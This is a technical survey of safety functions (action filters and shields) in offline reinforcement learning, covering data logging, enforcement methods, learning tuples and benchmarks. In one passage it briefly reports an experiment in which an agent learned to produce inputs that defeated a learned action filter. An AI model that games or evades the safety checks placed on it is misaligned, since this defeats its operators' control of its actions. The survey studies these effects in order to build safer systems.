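# Safety functions in offline reinforcement learning: collecting data, training and deployment

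## Logged data, safe actions and the safety function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores. It usually learns by trial and error, trying actions, receiving scores for what follows, and shifting towards whatever scored well. In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the program must find a better way of acting using only a fixed log of past decisions and their results, produced by people or another controller. This approach is most attractive where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as with vehicles, power grids or the treatment of patients.

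A safety function checks each chosen action before the machine carries it out, and allows only the actions it can verify as safe. Offline learning comes from machine learning, while safety functions come mostly from control engineering and formal verification.

### A car and a wall

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain safety functions with a car that drives straight at a wall, and the same car is enough to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state $s$ holds everything that matters for what happens next: the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The action $a$ is an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full throttle), in metres per second squared, which the car keeps up for one second. The next state is then

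$$d' = d - v - \tfrac{a}{2}, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the score for one step. Suppose it is −1 for every second until the car stops within half a metre of the wall, so a quick arrival scores best. A separate signal, the cost, is 1 when the car hits the wall and 0 otherwise.

Add a transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the result is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The learner wants the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$. Many methods get there through a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return if the car takes action $a$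 in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Q-learning uses recorded transitions to move its estimate of the left side towards the right side. The maximum over $a'$ causes problems in offline learning.

### Learning from a fixed log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the learner has a static dataset of transitions $(s, a, s', r)$ and cannot add to it. The behaviour policy is the policy, controller or person whose actions produced the data. The learned policy runs on the real system only after training. To do better than the behaviour policy, it has to act differently in some states, so the learner must estimate what would have happened if those different actions had been taken.

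Suppose the log comes from careful drivers who brake early. It contains no case of full throttle five metres from the wall, so full throttle is an out-of-distribution action in that state. The neural network that represents $Q$ still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from states further back where full throttle did save time. If that value is too high, the maximum selects it, and the update copies the error into the values of the states that lead there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for this problem. The estimates need not be too high on average, because a maximum over many noisy estimates favours the ones that are too high. A learner that can still act will try the overrated action and can correct its estimate from the result, but a learner with a fixed log cannot.

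Careful operators avoid dangerous actions, so a log of good driving tends to lack examples of the actions that a safety function most needs to recognize.

Fujimoto and his co-authors tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard deep learning algorithm in three tests. In one, the agent learned from every transition in a million-step training run, with a lot of random noise added to the actions for variety. In another, it learned from a million transitions produced by a trained expert. In the third, two agents learned side by side from the same data, but only one chose the actions. In all three, the agent that did not collect the data did markedly worse than the one that did, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side test is the strongest evidence, because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The agent trained on expert data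 soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) suggests that the overrated actions lie mostly at the limits of the allowed range. The average action in its datasets had about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible magnitude, while the actions with the highest learned value were almost always at the limit. For the car, that would mean full throttle or full braking. There are many remedies, most of which keep the learned policy close to the data, but researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

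States, as well as actions, can fall outside the data. Levine and his co-authors illustrate this with a policy that copies correct actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. If the learner can visit those states and ask for the correct action there, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, and leaving out a constant, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is one. The first is uninformative, since a policy can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. This problem is usually called a lack of coverage, where coverage means how well the logged data represent the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

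### The safety function

A policy with a wrong value function will propose bad actions. Whether the machine carries them out is a separate matter, and that is where a safety function comes in. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is verified safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

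The verified-safe actions in a state are $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\}$. They form a subset of the actions that are actually safe, so the safety function $\varphi$ may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies this definition to drone flight.

With full braking, the car needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so its highest safe speed at distance $d$ is $\sqrt{2d}$. An action is safe if the state after it still respects that limit. If the car is 10 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second, coasting takes it to 7 metres at the same speed. It then needs 4.5 metres to stop, so coasting is safe. Full throttle takes it to 6.5 metres at 4 metres per second, where it needs 8 metres to stop, so full throttle is unsafe. The highest safe acceleration is about 0.65, so the verified-safe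 actions run from −1 to 0.65.

A car at 4.2 metres with the same speed of 3 has not yet hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. Full braking, the best action available, brings it to 1.7 metres, then to 0.2 metres, and into the wall in the third second. This state is infeasible, meaning that no sequence of actions avoids a later violation. A log would show a cost of 0 for it, since the cost marks only the collision, not the moment it became inevitable. Anyone who builds a safety function from logged costs has to infer that earlier moment.

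Control theorists call the largest set of states in which a controller can stay safe for ever the viability kernel. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by elimination. Let $\mathcal{K}_0$ be all states without a present violation, and let $\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K})$ be the states in which at least one action leads into $\mathcal{K}$ with certainty. Then

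$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{K}_k)$$

contains the states that can stay safe for $k+1$ more steps. The car at 4.2 metres survives two rounds and drops out in the third. Under mild continuity conditions the shrinking sets converge to the kernel.

A safety function can work without the whole kernel. One design computes some safe set in advance and checks that every possible next state falls inside it. Another keeps a fail-safe controller ready, simulates that controller taking over after the proposed action, and accepts the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. This second design copes better with complicated systems, where large safe sets are hard to compute. Hobbs et al. warn that a simulation at separate instants does not strictly prove safety between them, so it needs finer time steps or an added margin.

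### Why one step at a time is enough

The central guarantee is short. Assume that the system starts in a state with at least one verified-safe action, and that $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ only if every state that can follow is itself safe and again has a verified-safe action. The proof is by induction. The first state has a verified-safe action by assumption. If the current state has one, the system takes it, and by the definition of $\varphi$ the next state is safe and has one too. So the system never leaves the safe states and never runs out of permitted actions. (In a task of fixed length the last state only has to be safe, since no further action follows.)

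This argument does not depend on the policy, which can be half-trained, badly trained or human. In May 2016, an F-16 trainee lost consciousness over Arizona and his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This independence from the policy makes a safety function attractive after offline training, when nobody has had a chance to observe the policy's errors.

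What the argument does need is considerable.

The model of the system has to be conformant, meaning that its predicted set of outcomes contains everything the real system can do. If the car's brakes deliver only 0.8 metres per second squared on a wet road instead of 1, stopping from 3 metres per second takes about 5.6 metres instead of 4.5, and a safety function that assumes full braking power will approve states that are already infeasible. A conformant model would include the wet road and approve fewer actions. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable without such a model. They mention techniques that check a model against recordings of the real system, but these only test it on the behaviour that was recorded, which is the coverage problem again. Conformance seems to me the hardest requirement to meet in offline learning, where the log may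 be the only information about the system.

The error in the observed state must also have known bounds. If the distance sensor can be off by 30 centimetres, the function must allow an action only if it is safe at every distance in that range, and the perception software behind the sensor must be verified separately. With continuous states, it is usually impossible to list the safe actions in advance, so the function has to run at every step and finish in time. Some exact methods require too much computation for that. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute safe sets, at about four state variables.

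Engineers often also weaken the specification by counting as unsafe only the harm that the machine itself causes. Under this specification, a car that is standing still when another driver hits it still meets its guarantee. An overly restrictive function that approves only standing at the roadside also satisfies the proof, but it is useless.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The proposed action is the one the policy chooses, and the executed action is the one the machine carries out after the safety function acts. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the two differ. There are three common ways to turn a proposed action into an executed one.

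Action replacement executes the proposal if it passes and otherwise substitutes another safe action $\psi(s)$:

$$a^\varphi = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The substitute action can be chosen at random from the verified-safe actions or come from a fail-safe controller. For the car at 10 metres, full braking might replace the proposed full throttle.

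Action projection looks for the nearest safe action instead:

$$a^\varphi = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \varphi(s,\hat a)=1.$$

A safety function that caps throttle at 0.65 changes every higher proposal, including full throttle, to 0.65. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and earn the same reward, regardless of how far each was from being safe.

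Action masking acts before the choice. With a finite list of actions, it sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the policy gives braking, coasting and full throttle probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, masking out the throttle raises braking to 0.25 and coasting to 0.75. Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the whole action range down to a box of safe actions with the same centre. For the car at 10 metres, that box runs from −0.65 to 0.65, which excludes the hardest braking even though it is safe. At 4.5 metres, where full braking is the only safe action, no such box exists.

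All three methods give the same guarantee if the safety function is sound. They differ in how much computation they need and how they affect learning. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, replacement performed best on average.

### Grades of assurance

"Safe" covers promises of very different strength in this literature. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort them into levels.

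The weakest level only encourages safety, for instance through a limit on expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le \kappa$. A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip allows a hundred collisions in ten thousand trips. Most offline work on safety starts from a limit of this kind. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) states the problem as maximising reward while keeping expected cost below $\kappa$ and the policy close to the behaviour policy. The learner must also estimate that cost from the log, so extrapolation error can lead it to underestimate the cost of a dangerous action, just as it can lead it to overestimate the reward of a poor one.

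At the middle level, the constraint holds with probability at least $p$. Whether $p$ applies to each step or to a whole trip matters, because at 0.999 per step, with independent steps, a trip of a thousand steps has only about a 37% chance of being free of violations. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) offers a guarantee at this level from logged data.

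A limit on expected cost can limit the probability of a violation. If each violating step has a cost of 1, without discounting, the probability that a trip contains any violation is at most the expected total cost, so a limit of 0.01 keeps at least 99% of trips free of violations. Meeting that 99% target does not guarantee an expected cost within 0.01, because one trip in a hundred may contain a thousand violating steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats constraints on expected cost and on probability as related but not equivalent.

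A hard guarantee rules out violations for every outcome that the model includes. The induction argument gives this grade of guarantee, the only one that counts as "provably safe" in the sense that Krasowski and colleagues use. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions or voltage limits in a power system, and recommends softer ones for preferences and for training in simulation.

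### Before and after training

In offline training, the learner cannot crash anything because it learns from logged data without acting. Koirala and colleagues present this as the main safety argument for the method. But collecting the data and deploying the policy can still be dangerous. In autonomous driving, for example, someone has to drive the car to produce the log, and the trained policy eventually has to drive it. In medicine, one of the examples in Levine and colleagues, the log consists of real treatment histories, and clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient.

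Most theory of safety functions assumes that the function filters the policy's actions during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy loses no final performance if it trains and then runs behind the same perfect safety function, one that blocks only the actions it must. An offline learner, however, sends no actions to a real machine during training, so the safety function has nothing to correct at that stage. It can act on the machine only during data collection and after deployment.

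Krasowski and colleagues briefly made the same division in their survey, first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. They wrote that provably safe methods can be used in offline learning, with the safety function in place during deployment and most likely also during data collection if the data is collected in a safety-critical environment. They left more specific advice to future research because it would require experiments. Their own experiments, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, used only online algorithms.

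## Collecting data while a safety function corrects actions

People who collect offline learning data on a dangerous machine usually leave its safety function on. Each logged record then depends on both the behaviour policy, which proposed an action, and the safety function, which may have changed it.

The car is again 10 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, and the behaviour policy is an impatient driver who proposes full throttle. Only accelerations from −1 to 0.65 pass the check, so the safety function projects the proposal to 0.65, which the car executes. One second later the car is about 6.7 metres from the wall and moving at 3.65 metres per second, with a reward of −1 and a cost of 0. The logging software now has to record the step as a transition $(s,a,s',r)$, which has room for only one of the two actions, the proposed one or the executed one.

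Engineers collecting the data must choose how the safety function turns proposed actions into executed ones and which action to record. Both choices limit what an offline learner can later do with the log.

### How enforcement changes the logged actions

Suppose a state offers four ordered actions, from the most cautious to the boldest. The behaviour policy proposes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the fourth is unsafe. Let $u(s)$ be the probability that a proposal fails the check, here 0.4, and let $\rho(a \mid s)$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the place of a failed proposal. The machine then executes each action with probability

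$$\mu(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + u(s)\,\rho(a \mid s).$$

Krasowski and colleagues describe action replacement in essentially this way, and the formula also fits masking and projection in this example. The methods differ only in how they redistribute the 0.4 probability. Random replacement splits it equally among the three safe actions, while masking divides it in proportion to the probabilities they already had. A fail-safe controller that always picks the first action assigns all of it to that action, and projection assigns all of it to the third action, the nearest safe one.

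| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Random safe replacement | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fail-safe replacement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

An offline learner needs examples of the actions its new policy will take. If the best policy takes action 1 in this state, a thousand visits to the state produce about 500 examples of that action under fail-safe replacement, 233 under random replacement, 167 under masking and 100 under projection. The gaps widen over several steps. If the same probabilities applied at every step, action 1 would occur five times in a row once in 32 attempts under fail-safe replacement and once in 100,000 under projection.

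Usually nobody knows in advance which action is best, so the frequency of the least frequent safe action matters most. Random replacement keeps this frequency highest, at no less than 0.233 in this example, but the substitute actions ignore the task, which passengers or plant operators may not tolerate. Masking keeps the proportions between the safe actions, so the log still reflects the driver's preferences among them. Fail-safe replacement adds a lot of data about one action. If that action is an emergency stop, much of the log will consist of emergency stops and their aftermath.

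When actions are continuous, projection also produces a large cluster of identical actions at the boundary of the safe range and much less data from its interior. It can also restrict which actions are safe in the next state. After the car executes 0.65, its speed is exactly the highest from which it can still stop, so the only verified-safe action is full braking. The same holds at every later step until the car stops at the wall. If a safety function uses projection to correct an impatient driver, the log therefore contains one step at 0.65 followed by several seconds of full braking, with a single action for each of those braking states. If the safety function instead replaced the driver's unsafe action with full braking, the car would be at 7.5 metres and 2 metres per second after the first step, where every action is safe again.

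Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left very few safe actions to choose from. They suggest projecting unsafe actions to a point inside the safe range, with a margin that the learner could adjust.

No form of enforcement produces an example of action 4. The log also lacks any safe action that the safety function could not verify as safe. If engineers later build a less conservative function that approves such an action, the old log will contain no data on the action's results.

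### Which action to pair with the outcome

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to turn a corrected step into training data, which they call learning tuples. In all four, the next state is the one that the executed action really led to. For the car's first second they look like this, with a penalty of ten times the squared distance between the two actions:

| Tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
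|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 (proposed) | −1 |
| Adaption penalty | 1 (proposed) | −1 − 1.2 = −2.2 |
| Safe action | 0.65 (executed) | −1 |
| Both | two records, one as in each of the two rows above | −2.2 and −1 |

The naive tuple pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. Q-learning on such records moves $Q(s,1)$ towards

$$r(s,0.65) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state after an acceleration of 0.65. That is also the target for $Q(s,0.65)$. The learner concludes that full throttle is exactly as good as 0.65, and so is everything in between. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves this equality for projection in general and calls the result a flat-lining critic, "critic" being the usual name for a learned value function.

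This correctly describes the car together with its safety function, since proposing full throttle does lead to 0.65, but it is badly wrong for the car alone, which would be unable to stop before the wall if full throttle were actually applied. With fail-safe replacement, the mislabelled log even contains steps in which full throttle appears to slow the car from 3 to 2 metres per second. Anyone who estimates the car's dynamics from those records will get them wrong.

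Values learned from naive tuples therefore hold only while the same safety function stays in place. Removing the function invalidates them and is dangerous. Switching from projection to fail-safe replacement keeps the car safe but also invalidates them, because the learner's estimate of what happens after it proposes full throttle is then wrong. If the safety function stays the same, the naive tuple is defensible. The optimality proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* covers a policy that trains behind a filter and stays behind it.

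Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured how often robots collide when the safety filter used in training is removed. They simulated small teams of robots crossing an arena with obstacles, while a central filter projected the team's proposed actions onto safe ones. Their log keeps both the proposed and the executed actions. The filter kept training collision-free, and they switched it off after training three robots among four obstacles. Policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common online algorithm, then collided in 98.3% of 300 episodes. Policies trained with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that evaluates only actions found in the data, learned from the executed actions and collided in 8.0%. The comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the recorded action, so it doesn't show how much of the difference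 comes from the recorded action.

The remaining 8% has to do with states missing from the data. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policies had no examples of how to get out of one. With sixteen robots in the arena instead of three, both kinds of policy collided in every episode. Without running the robots again, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial states in which robots head towards obstacles or each other, computed the filter's action in each one, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. This removed the collisions on the original three-robot task and, with sixteen robots, cut them to between 2% and 13% of episodes, depending on the variant. The method works because a model-based safety function can evaluate a state that the machine has never been in. A safety function learned from the log would have to extrapolate to such states.

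### Learning from executed actions

The safe-action tuple records the action that the system actually executed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) explains why this makes the learner independent of the safety function. The paper distinguishes the policy that the learner specifies from the "empirical policy", which is the distribution of actions that the system executes ($\mu$ in the formula above). The equation for the optimal values $Q^*$ contains only rewards, transitions and a maximum over actions, so it does not depend on how the executed action was chosen. A learner that solves this equation from executed actions therefore finds the optimal values of the unmodified system.

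Objectives that score a policy by the reward it earns with the corrections in place can favour states where the corrections are less restrictive, or proposals that the check fails to catch. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

Their result about optimal values has a catch for logged data. Q-learning is only sure to find those values if it sees every action in every state, and a hard safety function prevents exactly that. The maximum still ranges over action 4, for which the log has no examples, so the value there is pure extrapolation. The naive tuple gives the learner a false label for the unsafe action, and the safe-action tuple gives it no label at all. One repair is to take the maximum only over verified-safe actions:

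$$r(s,a^\varphi) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Krasowski and colleagues use this form for Q-learning with masking. A learner can apply it offline if the log includes the actions verified as safe in each state, or if someone can run the safety function again on the logged states.

Learning values for executed actions may be slow because every target action has to pass through the safety filter. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this approach, but each pass means solving an optimization problem, which made training about six times slower. The paper learns from proposed actions instead, and reports that training could then stall completely. When the filter maps most of the action range to the same executed action early in training, the learned value no longer depends on the action, so the policy has no direction in which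 to improve.

The adaption penalty addresses that problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* gives the usual form, $w\,\lVert a - a^\varphi \rVert^2$, which grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With $w = 10$, a proposal of full throttle incurs a penalty of 1.2 and a proposal of 0.8 incurs about 0.2, so the learner can tell them apart again and has a reason to move towards the safe range. The penalty also changes the objective, and a large weight can push the policy away from safe, fast actions near the boundary. If a fixed log holds both actions and the original reward, engineers can compute the penalty afterwards and try several weights. They lose that option if they add the penalty to the reward before saving it.

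Using both tuples creates two records for every corrected step. At an intervention rate of 40%, a thousand steps become 1,400 records, and 57% of them come from corrected steps. This may not matter for an online learner, but an offline learner that is supposed to stay close to the data will treat corrected steps as more common than they were, unless it reweights them.

Some algorithms need the proposed action whether the learner treats the safety function as part of the environment or as part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the two views lead to identical updates for methods that have a stochastic policy and learn only the value of each state. Both updates use the probability of the proposed action, so a log of executed actions alone would not be enough to compute them.

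### What the log should hold

If the log keeps only one action per step, later users can build only one of the four tuples from it. Storage costs little compared with running the machine, so it makes sense to save enough to rebuild all four.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| State, next state, original reward and cost | The ordinary transition |
| Proposed action | Naive and penalty tuples, and the distance of the proposal from the safe range |
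| Executed action | The true dynamics and reward |
| Intervention flag, with its source | Separates corrections by the function, a fail-safe controller or a person |
| Verified set $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ | Restricts the maximum during learning, and shows which actions the function rejected |
| Probability of the executed action, $\mu(a^\varphi \mid s)$ | Estimating from the log how a different policy would do |
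| Version of the safety function and type of enforcement | Identifies the combined system that the proposed actions refer to |

Gadipudi and colleagues save the two actions along with the observations and rewards. The verified set takes little more space, with four bits for four actions. Their filter represents the safe actions with linear inequalities, so saving two sets of coefficients per constraint would be enough to reconstruct the set later.

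The probability is the field people are most likely to get wrong. In the table of four actions, the behaviour policy proposes action 3 with probability 0.3, but under projection the machine executes it with probability 0.7. The standard way to estimate from the log how a policy that always takes action 3 would perform is to weight each logged reward by the new policy's probability divided by the old one. If the log records 0.7, the weight is 1.43 on the 70% of steps where action 3 was executed and zero on the rest, which averages to 1 as it should. If it records 0.3, the weight on those steps is 3.33 and the average is 2.33, so the estimated reward is more than twice as large as it should be. Continuous projection complicates this because the boundary point has a probability of its own, while the actions inside the range have only a density. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*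 notes that the projected policy generally has no closed formula, so it is best to save the behaviour policy's parameters as well.

An executed action may fail the safety check even when the log flags an intervention. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter for robots with inertia sometimes finds no acceleration that satisfies every constraint. It then allows a violation but penalizes it, so that it can still return a solution. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors sometimes made their projection problems unsolvable, so they had to reuse an earlier solution or call a fail-safe controller. Both events belong in the log because they explain executed actions that the usual rule would not have produced.

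Runs that end early also need a label. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield covers only some states, and a run stops or resets when the system leaves them. Without a label, a learning algorithm could treat such a stop as the normal end of the task and set all future rewards to zero.

Human supervisors also correct actions, and robotics has a format for recording this. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) records the robot's action at each step, the person's corrective action (empty if there was none) and an intervention indicator. While the person is in control, the software still computes what the robot would have done, without executing it. This resembles the log described above, but the indicator means something different. *MILE* (2025), a method that models when people intervene, assumes that the supervisor acts on a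 prediction that the robot will fail, without seeing the action it has chosen in that state. A step without an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the action was safe, whereas an action that passes a safety function's check is proven safe, provided the model behind the check is correct. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes people taking over when exploration becomes unsafe or merely unproductive, so a useful log would include the supervisor's reason. The exact probability of a human correction is unknown, so anyone who uses the data later has to estimate it.

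Different parts of one learning system may need different columns of this log. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional robots, uses the probabilities of the proposed actions to improve its task policy. It trains a separate safety value function from stored transitions, and in its humanoid experiments it keeps the backup controller close to the executed actions to limit extrapolation error. It also retains old transitions that were unsafe or close to the boundary, because the policy stops producing them as it gets safer. A hard safety function would have prevented the unsafe transitions, so the log would not contain them.

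### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is the broadest comparison of enforcement methods and tuples. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances of limited size. For each task they computed one set of safe states in advance and used it for all three kinds of enforcement, so differences in the results do not come from differences in the check.

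The experiments used five algorithms, each trained with ten random seeds. Two were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), one for continuous and one for discrete actions. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just produced. The other three, TD3, SAC and DQN, are off-policy, so they can reuse old transitions from other policies.

Every combination with a safety function had zero violations. Without one, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 on the quadrotor after training. Random replacement gave the highest reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. With SAC on the quadrotor, for example, the safety function changed about 5% of actions under random replacement and about 50% under projection. With TD3, however, masking did slightly better than replacement.

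Among the tuples, the adaption penalty had the best average reward and the lowest intervention rate. The safe-action tuple helped with projection and hurt with replacement. These averages hide a split between the algorithms, which is visible in the mean reward of the trained quadrotor policies under random replacement (closer to zero is better):

| Tuple | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
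|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Safe action | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

With the safe-action tuple, discrete PPO ends up proposing unsafe actions in 82% of steps. This is because PPO assumes that the recorded actions came from its current policy, but the tuple records executed actions, which often did not. The tuple does not harm TD3 or SAC, where the differences are no larger than the spread between runs, and it does not clearly harm DQN. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend it only for off-policy methods. Offline learning is off-policy by definition, so the benchmark's main evidence against recording executed actions comes from algorithms that offline learning cannot use.

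Even the off-policy results may not carry over to offline training. TD3, SAC and DQN kept collecting data throughout the benchmark, so each time they proposed an action whose value they overestimated, they gained a new record of what happened with the safety function in place. The penalty also depends on continued data collection, because it steers the learner towards proposals that it can then try out. With a fixed log, the penalty only changes the scores of proposals that the behaviour policy made.

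The low intervention rate of random replacement is also partly due to learning, because the policy adapted its proposals to the enforcement method. A human driver or an old controller may not adapt at all. Without adaptation, replacement and projection correct the same proposals in a given state, and their intervention rates differ only because they lead to different states afterwards. Random replacement still gives better coverage, but that follows from the arithmetic above and the benchmark did not test it. All the scores come from policies that ran with the safety function in place, so they cannot show how a tuple affects a policy once the safety function is removed.

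For a new log, the safest course is probably to save everything and use the executed action by default.

### Choosing what to collect

So far we have taken the behaviour policy as given. Engineers who can choose it may want one that makes the log more informative. A separate literature covers how to do this "safely", though the word usually has a weaker meaning there.

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) requires the expected reward during collection to stay above a fraction $\alpha$ of what an existing policy earns. In the example with four actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the existing policy gives no action a probability above 0.4. Choosing uniformly gives each action a probability of 0.25, so it earns at least 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%, of the existing policy's expected reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the constraint therefore permits uniform collection, which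 is the most informative choice by the paper's criterion but takes the unsafe fourth action a quarter of the time.

*SaVeR* (2024) considers a situation that fits offline learning well, in which someone has learned a policy from logged data, has never run it, and wants to collect a little data to evaluate it. It also defines safety as an expected return close to that of a baseline policy. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more relevant here because it limits expected cost. It uses earlier logged data to design a behaviour policy whose estimates vary no more than those from running the policy under evaluation, and whose expected cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times that policy's. If the policy under evaluation crashes on 2% of trips and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 2.2%.

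None of these constraints rules out an individual dangerous action. They could still be useful together with a safety function. The safety function would determine which actions are allowed, and the collection design would set how often to try each of them. In the example, actions 1 to 3 would each be tried a third of the time, which is more even than any row of the first table.

A fixed safety function also limits which actions the data can cover, and some recent work tries to change that limit during collection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a method for computing a shield from a fixed dataset and recomputes the shield as new data arrive. The system sometimes has to try a forbidden action to learn whether it is safe, so improving the shield faster makes collection less safe. When the shield blocks a proposed action, the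 paper's version executes the allowed action with the highest current value estimate. This is good for reward, but it moves all the blocked probability to one action, as a fail-safe controller does, and that action changes as the learner's estimates change. Anyone who reuses the log therefore needs to know which estimates the system was using at each step.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* uses a more cautious method, which starts with a shield that already covers some states and separates two kinds of runs. One kind is used to propose a larger shield, and the other, collected under its own protocol, is used to certify it. The larger shield is used only if it passes the test on the certification data. This separation prevents a shield from looking safe merely because it fits the data used to propose it. An ordinary log can also allow a separate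 test later if it marks which runs nobody has used for design.

A policy that imitates a clean log carries no strict guarantee of safety if it replaces the safety function in later rounds of collection. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits such a policy to transitions that never visit an unsafe state, but according to the paper, the fitted policy can still give some probability to behaviour outside the data. The paper uses the fitted policy only to keep the learned policy near the data.

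Engineers can also prepare for corrections that will come after training. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a real robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learned by imitating demonstrations. When obstacles blocked the usual path, a safety filter steered the arm around them and into positions that the demonstrations had never covered, where the model often failed at its task. The researchers therefore varied the demonstrations without increasing their number. With no obstacle present, the demonstrators took curved paths or passed to the left or right, as well as taking the direct path. This raised the share of trials that were both safe and successful from 0% for the nominal policies to as much as 90%.

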